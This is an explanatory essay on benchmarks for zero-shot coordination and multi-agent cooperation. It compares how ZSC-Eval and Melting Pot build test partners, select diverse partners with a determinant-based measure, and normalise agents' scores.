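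The same penalty can have very different effects in different kitchens. It applies only at the dispenser, so in Counter Circuit the ego agent can put onions on the central counter and the partner can carry them to the pot without a penalty. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the onions and dishes from the pots and serving point. If the partner is on the side with the pots, it can't reach the dispenser, so the penalty changes nothing. If it is on the other side, only it can fetch onions, and it would lose 40 points on every soup. It would then learn not to fetch any, and the filter would remove it because the pair would deliver no soup.

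Changing the size of the fine may make less difference. A fine of 10 per onion is still well above 6.7, so it should produce nearly the same cook as a fine of 20. A long list of candidates can therefore contain many near-duplicates, which is why Wang and colleagues then select a much smaller set for the test.

### Written behaviours and sampled ones

A low score in Melting Pot is fairly easy to interpret because a person thought of each partner's behaviour before building it. A population that does well among altruists in Clean Up and badly among free riders has probably not learned to clean when nobody else will. The weights of a ZSC-Eval partner show which events it was rewarded for, but as the onion example illustrates, they can't tell us what it does in a given kitchen. However, going through a grid of weights turns up combinations that a designer might never think of, such as a cook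 rewarded for putting ingredients in pots but penalised for touching dishes. The grid also depends less on the designer's favourite theories. Agapiou and colleagues took some of their Melting Pot scenarios from institutional economics and evolutionary biology, so their bots include the free riders and reciprocators that those fields study.

Melting Pot's puppets can follow conditional strategies, whereas ZSC-Eval's partners have fixed preferences. A cook with fixed preferences still reacts to its companion, for instance by fetching a dish when the companion has filled a pot, but an onion-averse cook won't start fetching onions in return for help. An ego agent only has to learn what such a partner prefers. With a puppet that reciprocates, it also has to consider how its own behaviour will change the partner's. Wang and colleagues' formula allows events such as "fetched an onion just after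 the other cook did", since $\phi$ takes everyone's actions into account, but their list has no such event.

The two pools also differ in hostility, since only Melting Pot includes social dilemmas. Its designers can drop the game's reward and instead reward a bot for defecting. In Boat Race, for example, two players row a boat together, and Agapiou and colleagues rewarded some bots only for flailing with their oars, which wastes the other rower's effort. ZSC-Eval's limits and filter are meant to keep out saboteurs, with whom every ego agent would score near zero, because Wang and colleagues want partners with whom a good agent can succeed. As a result, the pool also leaves out partners who are confused, careless or no help, and an agent that works with people will meet some of those.

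### Partners that neither method makes

Neither benchmark includes partners that learn during play. A puppet can change its goal and a cook can react to a full pot, but their policies stay fixed, so they respond the same way in the hundredth game as in the first. People, however, get used to a partner. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) make training partners with nearly the same method, and warn that people told to score as high as possible may adapt to the AI's strategy.

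Yu and colleagues also prove that for any policy, some hidden reward function exists under which that policy is part of an equilibrium. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this trivially, because it makes all policies equally good for the partner. The result doesn't imply that rewards for a short list of events will produce the full range of human play. Yu and colleagues also restrict it to "non-adaptive and consistent" partners, whose policies depend only on the current state of the game. This excludes someone who learns from one game to the next, as well as a player who holds a grudge, unless the state includes a record of past betrayals.

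Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the events need "careful handcraft", that a designer has to understand the environment and the task thoroughly, and that no list of events is likely to cover everything that happens in use. In the toolkit's documentation, however, they describe events as relatively easy to implement and their weights as convenient to design. Both descriptions can be true, because counting passes in a football game is much easier than knowing whether passing is what distinguishes one teammate from another.

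Wang and colleagues suggest that language models could help to design rewards. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) describes using one to choose reward weights for Overcooked. The model received the game's code and the results of earlier training runs, and proposed ten sets of weights intended to produce ten different policies. Some put most of the reward on filling pots, and others gave little for picking up dishes. But the model chose weights only for six events that the code already rewarded, so people had still decided which events could be rewarded.

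A list of events can miss behavior that affects coordination. Carroll and colleagues saw collisions in the ring-shaped kitchen that depended on walking direction, but ZSC-Eval's list has only one event for movement, which has a weight of zero and doesn't specify direction. ZSC-Eval's partners may well walk in different directions, but only because separate training runs happened to settle on different habits.

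## Choosing partners by the variety of responses they call for

ZSC-Eval's grid of preferences produces up to 194 candidate partners per kitchen, and many of them need the same kind of help. Suppose 90 out of 100 candidates never fetch onions and the other 10 never serve soup. An agent that always fetches onions might earn all of the achievable reward with the 90 and a fifth of it with the 10, averaging 92%. An agent that always serves soup would average 28%, although it has also learned one of the two skills. In a test with one partner of each kind, both agents would average 60%.

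A 90-to-10 split here would only reflect how many combinations of the designer's chosen weights produce cooks who won't fetch onions, whereas it would be reasonable if such cooks were in fact nine times as common. *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the ZSC-Eval paper, therefore selects a small set of candidates, so that an agent can't score well merely because it suits the most common ones. A small set also requires fewer games. With 50 games per partner for each of five training seeds, testing one method takes 5,000 games with 20 partners and would take 48,500 with all 194.

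### Different partners, same response

Many differences in a partner's behaviour make no difference to what the other player should do, so selecting the partners who behave most differently can produce a set that calls for only one response. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which two players earn a reward only if they walk to the same landmark, A or B. A group of teammates might take different winding routes to A, but walking to A is a good response to every one of them, and an agent that trains with them never learns to go to B. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial. Two teammates, one who heads for A and one who heads for B, would teach the agent more. They would also test it better, since teammates who all walk to A test only one skill.

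To avoid partners that differ only superficially, Rahman and colleagues train several partners at once, each with its own intended companion, and estimate each companion's return with every partner. Their metric, BRDiv, is high when companions do well with their own partners but badly with the others. Two partners who both walk to A lower the score, because the companion of one also succeeds with the other. Agents that trained with these partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than agents whose training partners differed in their actions or paths. Rahman and colleagues meant the method for training, but University of Stuttgart code for a partner-design project includes a version of BRDiv for making evaluation partners.

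*Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-Ended Learning in Zero-Sum Games* had already drawn a similar distinction for competitive games. It separates variety in what policies do from variety in how they perform against different opponents, and finds that many existing measures capture only one of the two.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines the ideal more exactly. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. In the ten-lever game from the first section, every partner has a best response that always pulls the same lever, even if the partner chooses among the levers at random in any proportions. The ten policies that each pull a fixed lever therefore form a coverage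 set. The set is also minimal, because the only best response to a partner who always pulls the fourth lever is to pull it too, and the same is true of the other nine. So ten test partners, one per lever, call for every response that the game can require.

Most games have far too many policies to work through this way. Rahman, Cui and Stone instead train a fixed number of partners and companions under two constraints. With each partner, the intended companion must do better than every other companion by at least a small margin. Each companion must also do better with its own partner than with any other.

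They prefer these constraints to metrics such as BRDiv, which push the returns of mismatched pairs as low as possible. Such metrics can train a partner to sabotage the game with anyone but its intended companion. They can also exclude a useful partner whose conventions are partly compatible with another's. Suppose partners X and Y each earn 10 points with their own companion and 8 with the other's, while partner Z earns 5 with its own companion, and Z and X earn nothing when mismatched. If the metric adds matched returns and subtracts mismatched ones, X and Y together score 20 − 16 = 4, while X and Z score 15. The metric therefore favors Z over Y, even though playing well with Y requires a different response from playing well with X. The constraints allow both X and Y, because each earns 2 points more with its own companion than with the other's.

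Wang and colleagues adapt this ideal to testing. They call a set of test partners "diversity-complete" if the best responses to its members include the best responses to all reasonable partners. A partner is unreasonable if it scores below a game-specific threshold even when paired with its best response. They accept that nobody can find such a set exactly in a complex game, so they aim for an approximation. They choose among candidates that have already finished training, so the selection does not reward partners for becoming incompatible with one another.

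### From event counts to a determinant

To describe a candidate's approximate best response, the companion that trained with it, Wang and colleagues let the pair play and count how often each event on their list occurs. The average counts for candidate $i$ form a vector $\theta_i$. They then compare every two candidates by multiplying their counts event by event and adding up the products:

$$K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

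For a set $S$ of candidates, let $K_S$ be the part of the matrix $K$ that contains only the rows and columns of its members. The *best-response diversity* of the set is the determinant of this smaller matrix:

$$\text{BR-Div}(S) = \det K_S$$

The determinant equals the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors, this is the squared area of a parallelogram, which is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions, and zero when they lie on the same line.

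Suppose there are only two events, fetching an onion and serving a soup, and three candidates. The best response to the first candidate fetches four onions and serves nothing, so its vector is (4, 0). For the second it is (4, 1), and for the third (0, 3). The matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 16 & 0 \\ 16 & 17 & 3 \\ 0 & 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the possible sets score as follows:

| Best responses in the set | Calculation | BR-Div |
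|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (4, 1) | 16 × 17 − 16 × 16 | 16 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 3) | 16 × 9 − 0 × 0 | 144 |
| (4, 1) and (0, 3) | 17 × 9 − 3 × 3 | 144 |
| All three | 16 × (17 × 9 − 3 × 3) − 16 × (16 × 9 − 3 × 0) | 0 |

A tester with room for two partners should take the third candidate and either of the others. Adding a candidate multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from its vector to the nearest weighted sum of the vectors already in the set. The third candidate's vector, (0, 3), is 3 away from the line through the origin and (4, 0), so adding it to a set containing (4, 0) multiplies the determinant by 9. The vector (4, 1) is 1 away from that line, so adding it instead leaves the determinant at 16.

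### Searching for the best set

Trying every pair is feasible with three candidates, but there are about six million billion ways to choose ten from 176. Wang and colleagues therefore sample sets from a *determinantal point process*, which here draws each set of a given size with probability proportional to its determinant. Gautier, Polito and colleagues (2018), who developed software for this kind of sampling, explain that it favours items whose feature vectors span a large volume. In the example, a draw of two candidates would return the near-duplicates about 5% of the time and each of the other two pairs about 47%.

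A single draw can still produce a poor set. According to the documentation for max-div, a tool for selecting diverse subsets, such samplers do not search for the set with the largest determinant, and finding that set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues repeat the draw many times and keep the set with the largest determinant. An example command in their toolkit's documentation asks for ten partners and sets a parameter N to 1,000,000, probably the number of draws. A million draws cover a tiny fraction of the possible sets, although the sampling favors sets with larger determinants. A second search could return a different set with nearly the same determinant.

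Wang and colleagues then add weaker partners. They use checkpoints, which are copies of the selected partners saved earlier in training, and choose those that earn about half as much with their best response as the finished partner earns with its own. They train a new best response for each checkpoint. The final set has 20 partners in most kitchens, which fits ten selected candidates and one checkpoint of each. It has 30 in Asymmetric Advantages and in Asymmetric Coordination, a larger kitchen that Wang and colleagues derived from Asymmetric Advantages.

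The checkpoints add slow or clumsy partners, and an agent may have to take over some of their work. But these partners are included for their skill level, with no check on whether they call for new responses. For example, a half-trained cook that avoids onions may need the same help as its fully trained version.

### What the determinant leaves out

The three candidates in the example score zero as a set because two events allow only two independent directions. Any set with more members than independent features has a determinant of zero, however sensible its members are. The rule can also exclude a useful partner from a smaller set. Suppose the set already contains the first and third candidates, and another partner calls for a response of (2, 1.5), the average of theirs. Adding this partner would bring the determinant to zero, even with more events on the list, because its vector is an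 exact mixture of the other two. Yet an agent that can only fetch onions all game or serve soup all game might fail with this partner, because it has never had to switch between the two tasks.

The number of features therefore limits how many partners Wang and colleagues can choose. Their list for Overcooked has ten rows, but two rows cover onions, dishes and soups separately, which makes 14 kinds of event. With 14 features, every set of 15 partners would score zero, so the search could not rank them. Their chart for Asymmetric Coordination shows 15 selected partners, so $K$ presumably has more than 14 features. The same chart counts 14 kinds of event for each of the two cooks, which would make 28.

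If $K$ does use all 28, BR-Div measures something slightly different from what its name suggests, because it reflects the partner's events as well as the best response's. The 28 are also not fully independent. When every soup is worth the same, the number of deliveries determines the reward, and almost every onion a cook picks up ends up in a pot or on a counter.

The determinant also depends on how large the event counts are. Doubling all the counts in one vector quadruples the determinant. Two nearly identical best responses, (40, 0) and (40, 1), would score 1,600, while (4, 0) and (0, 3), which share no events, would score 144. Frequent events would affect the determinant most, since a cook can stand still for all 400 steps of a game but can deliver perhaps a dozen soups.

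The formula has no correction for this, but the published results suggest that Wang and colleagues rescaled the counts. Their charts show "normalized" event counts, and the largest determinants in their graph for Coordination Ring are around 40,000. Raw counts would give far larger numbers. Suppose one best response picks up 30 onions and puts them in pots, and another fetches ten dishes, fills them and delivers them. The determinant for this pair alone would be (30² + 30²) × (10² + 10² + 10²), or 540,000. They also can't have scaled every vector to length 1, because the determinant could then never exceed 1. Dividing each event's count by its highest value among the candidates would fit both the charts and the determinants. This would stop frequent events from dominating, but best responses that do a lot of everything would still have an advantage.

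Rescaling can't distinguish between responses that have the same totals. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a partner who walks clockwise and one who walks anticlockwise call for opposite responses. But the best responses may fetch and deliver exactly the same amounts, and then any set that contains both partners scores zero. BRDiv would separate them, because the best response to one partner would keep bumping into the other and get a lower reward.

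Event counts can also differ between best responses that work equally well. If a partner does nearly all the work itself, several responses may earn almost the same return, and chance in training determines which one is recorded as the best response. Two such partners could look quite different in $K$ even though either one's best response would suit both. One could check for this by playing each selected partner with every best response in the set, which takes only a hundred pairings for ten partners.

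### Does it beat choosing by the partners' own behaviour?

Wang and colleagues trained 176 candidates in Coordination Ring. For every set size from 2 to 15, they selected one set by BR-Div and another by *partner diversity*, the same determinant computed from the partners' own events. The sets chosen by BR-Div required more varied best responses, as measured by BR-Div.

The comparison scores both methods by the quantity that one of them maximizes, so that method was certain to win if its search worked. But if partners who behave differently always called for different responses, both methods would pick equally good sets and score the same. The gap between their scores therefore suggests that choosing partners by their behaviour loses some variety in the responses, as we would expect from the winding routes to landmark A. It does not show whether the set chosen by responses is a better test,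 for example whether it separates good agents from bad ones more reliably.

Wang and colleagues note that only sets of the same size are comparable. As the sets grow, their diversity first rises and then falls, which they tentatively attribute to correlated partners. A more exact explanation is that each new partner multiplies the determinant by a squared distance, so diversity falls once the available distances drop below 1. The set size at which it peaks therefore depends on the units used to count events and can't be read as the ideal number of partners.

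The same caution applies when Wang and colleagues use the determinant to assess the populations that other methods generate for training, in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. From the point where the determinant comes close to zero, they conclude that MEP, which encourages varied actions, and TrajeDi, which encourages varied trajectories, produce only eight diverse agents in a population of 15. Exact duplicates would have that effect, but so would several agents that each lie a short distance from the rest. Seven successive distances of 0.3 would shrink the determinant by a factor of about 20 million.

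The charts are better evidence because they show directly what the selected partners do. In Coordination Ring, the partners chosen by BR-Div use the counter more often than those chosen by partner diversity. In Asymmetric Coordination, they also deliver soup on both sides of the kitchen. ZSC-Eval neither rewards nor penalises partners for using the counter, so this habit came from their other preferences or from chance in training. The habit is useful to test because a cook who leaves onions on the counter needs another cook to pick them up.

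Wang and colleagues also report that the partners chosen by BR-Div behave most diversely in plots that compress the event counts into a few dimensions. This is a little odd, because selecting for partner diversity is supposed to maximize the diversity of the partners' behaviour. The compression may explain it, since the determinant uses all the dimensions and the plots keep only those along which the agents vary most.

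### Contrasts chosen by hand

Melting Pot has no automatic step of this kind. Its designers look at what the bots do and judge for themselves which ones will call for different responses. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, Agapiou and colleagues picked bots that habitually plant red as well as the green planters. A focal agent that always plants red would do well among the red planters even if it ignored them, but a poor score among the green planters would show that it does not adapt. If one counted red and green plantings as two events, the best responses to these two groups would give vectors pointing in completely different directions, so BR-Div would favour this pair too.

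Such reasoning can also find differences that event totals miss. The turn-taking bots in two of the Clean Up scenarios differ only in whether they clean or eat first. Over an even number of turns, the right response involves the same total cleaning and eating in both scenarios, so BR-Div would class them as duplicates, even though hasty agents make different mistakes in each.

However, designers who choose by hand have no measure of how much their scenarios repeat each other. Two other Clean Up scenarios, one with two reciprocating bots and the other with one, both require at least three focal players to clean some of the time. A population that has learned this skill may get credit for it twice, much like the agent that met 90 cooks who wouldn't fetch onions.

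BR-Div would take more work to apply in Melting Pot than in Overcooked. Melting Pot's bots often train among a mixture of other bots, none of which is meant to be a best response to them. The best response also depends on how many of the players are focal. Four focal players among three free riders benefit from cleaning together, but a single focal player among six free riders would clean almost entirely for the others' benefit.

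## Scoring an agent against partners of unequal ability

ZSC-Eval's pools mix finished partners with checkpoints that earn only about half as much, even with a best response. An agent that earns 60 points with one partner and 120 with another may therefore have played equally well in both games. The difference between partners can be much larger. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a different group on training cooperative agents, lists the highest return found for each of its own test partners. In Coordination Ring, this is 97 points with a hand-programmed cook that only puts onions in pots and 286 with one of the self-play agents. An agent that earns 95 points with each has nearly matched the highest return found with the onion cook, but has reached only a third of the highest found with the self-play agent.

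### Dividing by the best response

Wang and colleagues object to average returns on two grounds. An average return doesn't show how far an agent falls short of what it could have achieved, and it ignores the fact that some partners are more capable than others. Their alternative, *best-response proximity* or BR-Prox, starts from a ratio for each partner $\pi_i$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{J(\pi, \pi_i)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)}$$

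The numerator is the return of the ego agent $\pi$ with that partner. The denominator is the return of the partner's best response, written with a hat because it is an approximation found by training. BR-Prox combines these ratios into one number, most simply by taking their mean.

Suppose the best response earns 200 with a strong partner and 40 with a weak one, and two agents get these results (ratios in brackets):

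| Agent | With the strong partner | With the weak partner | Mean return | Mean BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 (0.50) | 40 (1.00) | 70 | 0.75 |
| Y | 150 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) | 80 | 0.50 |

Y has the higher mean return and X the higher mean BR-Prox. The two measures disagree because a mean return is also an average of the ratios, but one that weights each partner by its ceiling. If $b_i$ is the best response's return with partner $i$ and $\bar{b}$ is the average of these returns, then

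$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(\pi, \pi_i) = \bar{b} \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\, \rho_i$$

Here the strong partner has a weight of 5/6 and the weak one 1/6, whereas in BR-Prox they have equal weights.

Subtracting the agent's return from the ceiling would not have the same effect. Wang, Nativi and colleagues call this difference the *cooperative regret*. X has regrets of 100 and 0, which average 50, and Y has regrets of 50 and 30, which average 40, so Y is still ahead. The ceilings don't depend on which agent is playing, so the agent with the highest average return always has the lowest average regret.

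Both rankings are valid. A restaurant that wants as many soups as possible, and has both partners working equal hours, should hire Y, though the weak partner would much rather work with X. BR-Prox is the better measure of whether an agent can adapt to whoever it meets, but it is more sensitive to small differences with weak partners. If a soup earns 20 points, missing one lowers BR-Prox by 0.5 when the ceiling is 40 and by only 0.1 when it is 200.

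In ZSC-Eval's football scenario, the seven training methods rank in the same order by goals per episode and by BR-Prox, which divides an agent's score by that of a best response to the same partner. The BR-Prox values are about twice as high as the goal averages. Agents trained with TrajeDi, for example, averaged 0.40 goals and had a BR-Prox of 0.81, so even the best responses must have averaged only about half a goal with these partners.

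Dividing by the best response's return matters more when comparing partners. Wang and colleagues split their Overcooked partners at the median of their self-play returns and found that agents had lower BR-Prox with the stronger half. Raw returns could have suggested the opposite, because an agent can produce more soup playing moderately well with a strong partner than playing perfectly with a weak one.

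### Averaging only the middle half

Wang and colleagues use the *interquartile mean* for their headline figure. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 with eight partners. The ordinary mean is 0.675, while the interquartile mean uses only the middle four values and is 0.80. If the agent earned nothing with its two worst partners, the ordinary mean would fall to about 0.64, but the interquartile mean would still be 0.80.

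Wang and colleagues chose this average for its statistical reliability. Trimming limits the influence of an unusual training run, or of a partner whose best response trained so badly that the ratio means little. Both problems matter when a method has only five training seeds.

Still, trimming across partners is a strange choice for this pool, because it can leave out of the score the rare kinds of partner that the selection step makes sure to include. BR-Div picks partners because they call for different responses, so an agent is likely to do worst with partners that need a skill it lacks. In a kitchen with 20 partners, trimming removes the five lowest ratios. An agent that delivered no soup with five partners could therefore get the same score as one that did passably with them.

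How much the trimmed mean leaves out also depends on which values are trimmed. The formula trims across partners, but there are also five seeds, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 100 ratios for 20 partners are pooled before trimming. Suppose each seed produces an agent that fails completely with four partners and scores 0.8 with the other 16, and each seed fails with a different four. Pooling gives 20 zeros among 100 ratios, and trimming the lowest quarter removes them all, so the score is 0.8. Averaging over the seeds first gives every partner a ratio of 0.64, so the score is 0.64 with or without trimming. If all five seeds fail with the same four partners, both procedures give 0.8. In football, where the ego agent plays in 168 different combinations with six partners, trimming across combinations drops the 42 worst.

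Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval and the interquartile range alongside the score, but neither would reveal these failures. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the ratios, so it leaves out the same partners, and the confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the trimmed average.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues use the ordinary mean as their main figure and also report the median, the interquartile mean and the agent's ratio with its worst partner. In Cramped Room, agents trained with their method earned about 80% of the points available across nine partners, but only 34% of those available with the partner they handled worst, which an interquartile mean would normally exclude. The choice of average made little difference to which method came first in their experiments, although in Counter Circuit two methods tied on the median at 0.635 while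 their mean returns were 83 and 75.

For a pool built to expose missing skills, the mean and the minimum together are more useful than an average of the middle half of scores. The minimum also has weaknesses, because it depends on a single partner, whose ceiling may be wrong, and it can fall but never rise as the pool grows.

### Random agents and exploiters

BR-Prox is a ratio of returns, so it needs a meaningful zero. Adding 100 points to every return would change the ratios without changing any agent's behaviour. A meaningful zero is easy to find in Overcooked, where a useless partner can bring the team's return down to zero. It is harder to find in Melting Pot, where returns can be negative and an agent that moves at random may eat some apples by accident.

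Leibo and colleagues therefore place each population between the worst and the best result in the same scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the focal per-capita return, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all the populations compared. This *min-max normalisation* gives the worst population 0 and the best 1, and adding a constant to every return does not change the scores.

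Leibo and colleagues add two agents to the comparison to give the scale a sensible bottom and top. One picks its actions at random, ignoring what it sees. The other, an *exploiter*, trains directly on the test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps. If the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 50 and a tested population 40, the population scores 0.75.

An exploiter does not always win, even though it has an enormous advantage over the agents under test. Melting Pot 2.0 lists 16 scenarios, out of more than 250, in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent. One is the Clean Up scenario with three free riders. Others are in the cooking games, King of the Hill and Running with Scissors.

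Leibo and colleagues had already run into the problem in 2021, and they give two explanations. In some competitive games, the bots are too strong to learn against. An exploiter faces them at full strength from its first episode, whereas agents in self-play start against opponents as unskilled as themselves and improve together. In Clean Up, each exploiter maximizes its own reward, so several of them can get stuck in the dilemma that the scenario is meant to test. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group might give a better upper bound.

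The choice of learning algorithm also matters. In five of the 16 scenarios, all from the repeated version of Running with Scissors, Agapiou and colleagues replaced the failed exploiter with one trained with OPRE. The new one did very well, which showed that the bots could be exploited.

When an exploiter fails, the best of the tested populations can define the maximum score. Suppose the random agent and the exploiter both earn 10, and three trained populations earn 11, 12 and 14. The trained populations then score 0.25, 0.5 and 1, even if a competent population could have earned 100. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that scores in such scenarios look artificially high.

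A floor that is too low has a similar effect. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Mutual cooperation produces large positive returns and mutual defection produces returns around zero, but the random agent had a large negative return. If the random agent's return were −100 and the best population's were 10, a population of defectors with a return of 0 would score 0.91. The trained agents got high scores in Coins, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

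In one Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. The random agent therefore set the top of the normalised scale, and a trained agent that scored 0.9 would be almost as good as one that pressed buttons at random. A reader who sees only the normalised score could take it for a success, but the raw returns show that the trained agents were worse than no help.

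### When the ceiling is too low

ZSC-Eval's ceilings also come from training, and can be too low for the same reason. Suppose the true best response to a partner would earn 200, but training finds one that earns only 150. An agent that earns 120 then gets a BR-Prox of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The error probably varies between partners. A partner that is hard to learn with will tend to lower both the tested agent's return and the ceiling, so the hardest partners in the pool may look fairly easy.

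Wang, Nativi and colleagues measured how much these estimates can vary. Their method trains a best response alongside each partner it generates for training. For five such partners in Counter Circuit, they trained new best responses separately, with twice the training budget. The average difference was under one point, but the differences for individual partners were much larger. With one partner, the new best response earned 137 where the original had earned 113, so an agent that earned 100 with that partner would have a ratio of 0.88 by the old ceiling and 0.73 by the new one. With another, the new best response earned 149 where the original had earned 178, so a longer training run doesn't guarantee a higher ceiling.

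Wang, Nativi and colleagues train a best response to each test partner and use its score as a first estimate of the ceiling. Whenever any other policy scores higher with that partner, including a policy under evaluation, they raise the ceiling to match. The floor stays at zero, so their measure is still a form of BR-Prox, but no ratio can exceed 1. The correction is worth making because agents trained with many partners sometimes beat a best response trained with just one, as *JaxAHT* (2026) also found.

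The corrected ceilings are still only the best results anyone has found. If every policy tried does badly with a partner, that partner's ceiling remains too low. With these ceilings, scores also depend on the other agents in the comparison, as they do in Melting Pot, because a strong new agent can raise a ceiling and lower the other agents' ratios. Readers can't compare scores from two papers unless both use the same ceilings. Wang, Nativi and colleagues make this possible by publishing their ceiling for every partner, along with the unnormalised average returns.

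Melting Pot's maximum already includes the tested populations, so this correction would not change it. However, Melting Pot lacks a good first estimate of that maximum in scenarios where exploiters fail. Trying several learning algorithms and keeping the best result would help, as it did in Running with Scissors, and so would training some exploiters on the group's average reward.

### What happens to the other players

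All these scores measure how well the tested agents do. In a cooperative game, their partners get the same game reward, but BR-Prox leaves out the private bonuses and penalties that shaped those partners. If an ego agent gets an onion-averse cook to fetch onions, its score doesn't drop as long as the soups are delivered.

In Melting Pot, harming the bots doesn't lower an agent's main score. Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary measures that use the same test games. The first, the *background per-capita return*, is the bots' average return, which they normalise in the same way as the main score. They suggest that harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people.

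The second, *background positive-income equality*, measures how evenly the bots share what they earn. For $m$ bots with returns $r_i$, let $r_i^+$ be the return, or zero if the return is negative. Then

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^+}$$

$Q$ is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. If four bots earn 30, 10, 10 and 10, the differences add up to 120, and $Q = 1 - 120/480 = 0.75$. If they all earn the same, $Q$ is 1. Leibo and colleagues describe 0 as the value when only one bot earns anything, but their formula gives $1/m$ in that case, or 0.25 with four bots. Values from scenarios with different numbers of bots are therefore not quite comparable. Because negative returns are set to zero, a bot that loses 50 points counts the same as one that loses 5.

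They applied both measures to the agents from their 2021 experiments. They left out purely competitive games, where any gain for the focal players is a loss for the bots, and resident scenarios, which have few bots to average over. They mainly compared ordinary agents, which trained on their own rewards, with *prosocial* agents, which trained on the average reward of the whole group.

The bots earned more on average when they played with the prosocial version of each agent. This is expected, since prosocial agents learn to raise other players' rewards, but it shows that the behavior carried over to players they had never met. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the prosocial agents had learned poorly in training. When everyone shares a reward, an agent can receive it while others do the work, so it may never learn to contribute and would then be no help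 to unfamiliar players, even though it was trained to benefit others.

Prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' returns less equal. The clearest exception was Chicken in the Matrix, a game in which two players who both try to exploit each other get the worst outcome. There, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made the returns slightly less equal, probably because only some of the bots found a cooperative player to exploit.

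A high background return can come from a fair partnership or from bots exploiting the agent under test, since, as the Chicken result shows, bots that defect do well when they meet agents that let them. It therefore has to be read together with the focal return before it counts as evidence of good cooperation. A low background return is ambiguous too, because three extra players in an orchard leave fewer apples for the bots even if those players behave perfectly. Judging whether the agents did harm requires comparing them with other agents in the same places, as the normalised background return does.

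The prosocial agents that were better for the bots had lower main scores overall than the selfish ones, so a developer who selected agents by main score alone would often have chosen the version that left the other players worse off. Some entries in the later Melting Pot competition harmed the bots they played with.

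## What the withheld partners showed about trained agents

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on Melting Pot's original 21 substrates. A3C was a well-established general method, V-MPO was newer and among the strongest for single agents, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. They also trained a prosocial variant of each, rewarded with the group's average reward, except in purely competitive games, where that average is always zero. For each algorithm and substrate, they trained one group, with one agent per player position, for a billion steps per agent. They tested the agents with the withheld bots only after this training.

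V-MPO did best on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three were about equal in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did better in competitive ones such as King of the Hill. The contrast between selfish and prosocial agents is more informative than this ranking because it shows how a good training score can hide a weakness.

### Cooperators who had never met a defector

In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, eight players collect two resources, "stag" and "hare". When two players meet, the resources they carry determine their rewards. A player with three stags and one hare plays stag with a weight of 75%. Stag earns a high reward if the other player also brings stag and a low one otherwise, while hare is the safe choice.

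Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents earned about as much in training as the selfish versions, but they scored closer to the random agent when playing with the withheld bots. The same happened in Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix, where players gain by agreeing on one of two options but disagree about which is better. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors could exploit them in the test.

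A simplified payoff table shows how sharing rewards can drive defectors out of the training group. Suppose two stag players earn 4 each, a hare player always earns 2, and a stag player who meets a hare player earns nothing. Let $p$ be the share of stag players in the group. A selfish agent expects $4p$ from stag and 2 from hare, so it prefers stag only if more than half of the others play it. A prosocial agent also counts what its partner earns:

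$$\text{stag: } 8p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 6p \qquad \text{hare: } 2p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 2p$$

A prosocial agent prefers stag once $p$, the share of the group playing stag, exceeds a quarter. If 40% of the group plays stag early in training, selfish agents move towards hare and prosocial agents towards stag. Soon everyone in the prosocial group plays stag and earns 4, so these agents no longer practise with hare players. Among bots that always play hare, they earn nothing, while an agent that picks up resources at random, and so carries about half of each, would earn 1.

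Clean Up was the exception. Only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random there, because the game itself doesn't reward cleaning. Leibo and colleagues conclude that to do well across the suite, agents must be able to act selfishly or prosocially as the situation requires.

### A second round with a different winner

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger set of games in version 2.0, this time with three training runs per algorithm in each substrate. A3C, slightly modified and renamed ACB, moved from last place to first. V-MPO came second and OPRE last.

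Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from PopArt, a component that rescales an agent's estimates of future reward so that the same settings work in games with very different reward sizes. V-MPO had PopArt in both rounds, whereas ACB had it only in the second. OPRE also gained PopArt but still fell behind. They suggest that PopArt may have helped OPRE less, that the new scenarios may be harder for it, or that a change of hardware, which required retuning the agents, affected the algorithms differently. OPRE also combined information about the other players by simple averaging, which probably works poorly in large groups. Because so much changed at once, the new ranking is weak evidence about which algorithm is better at learning to deal with strangers.

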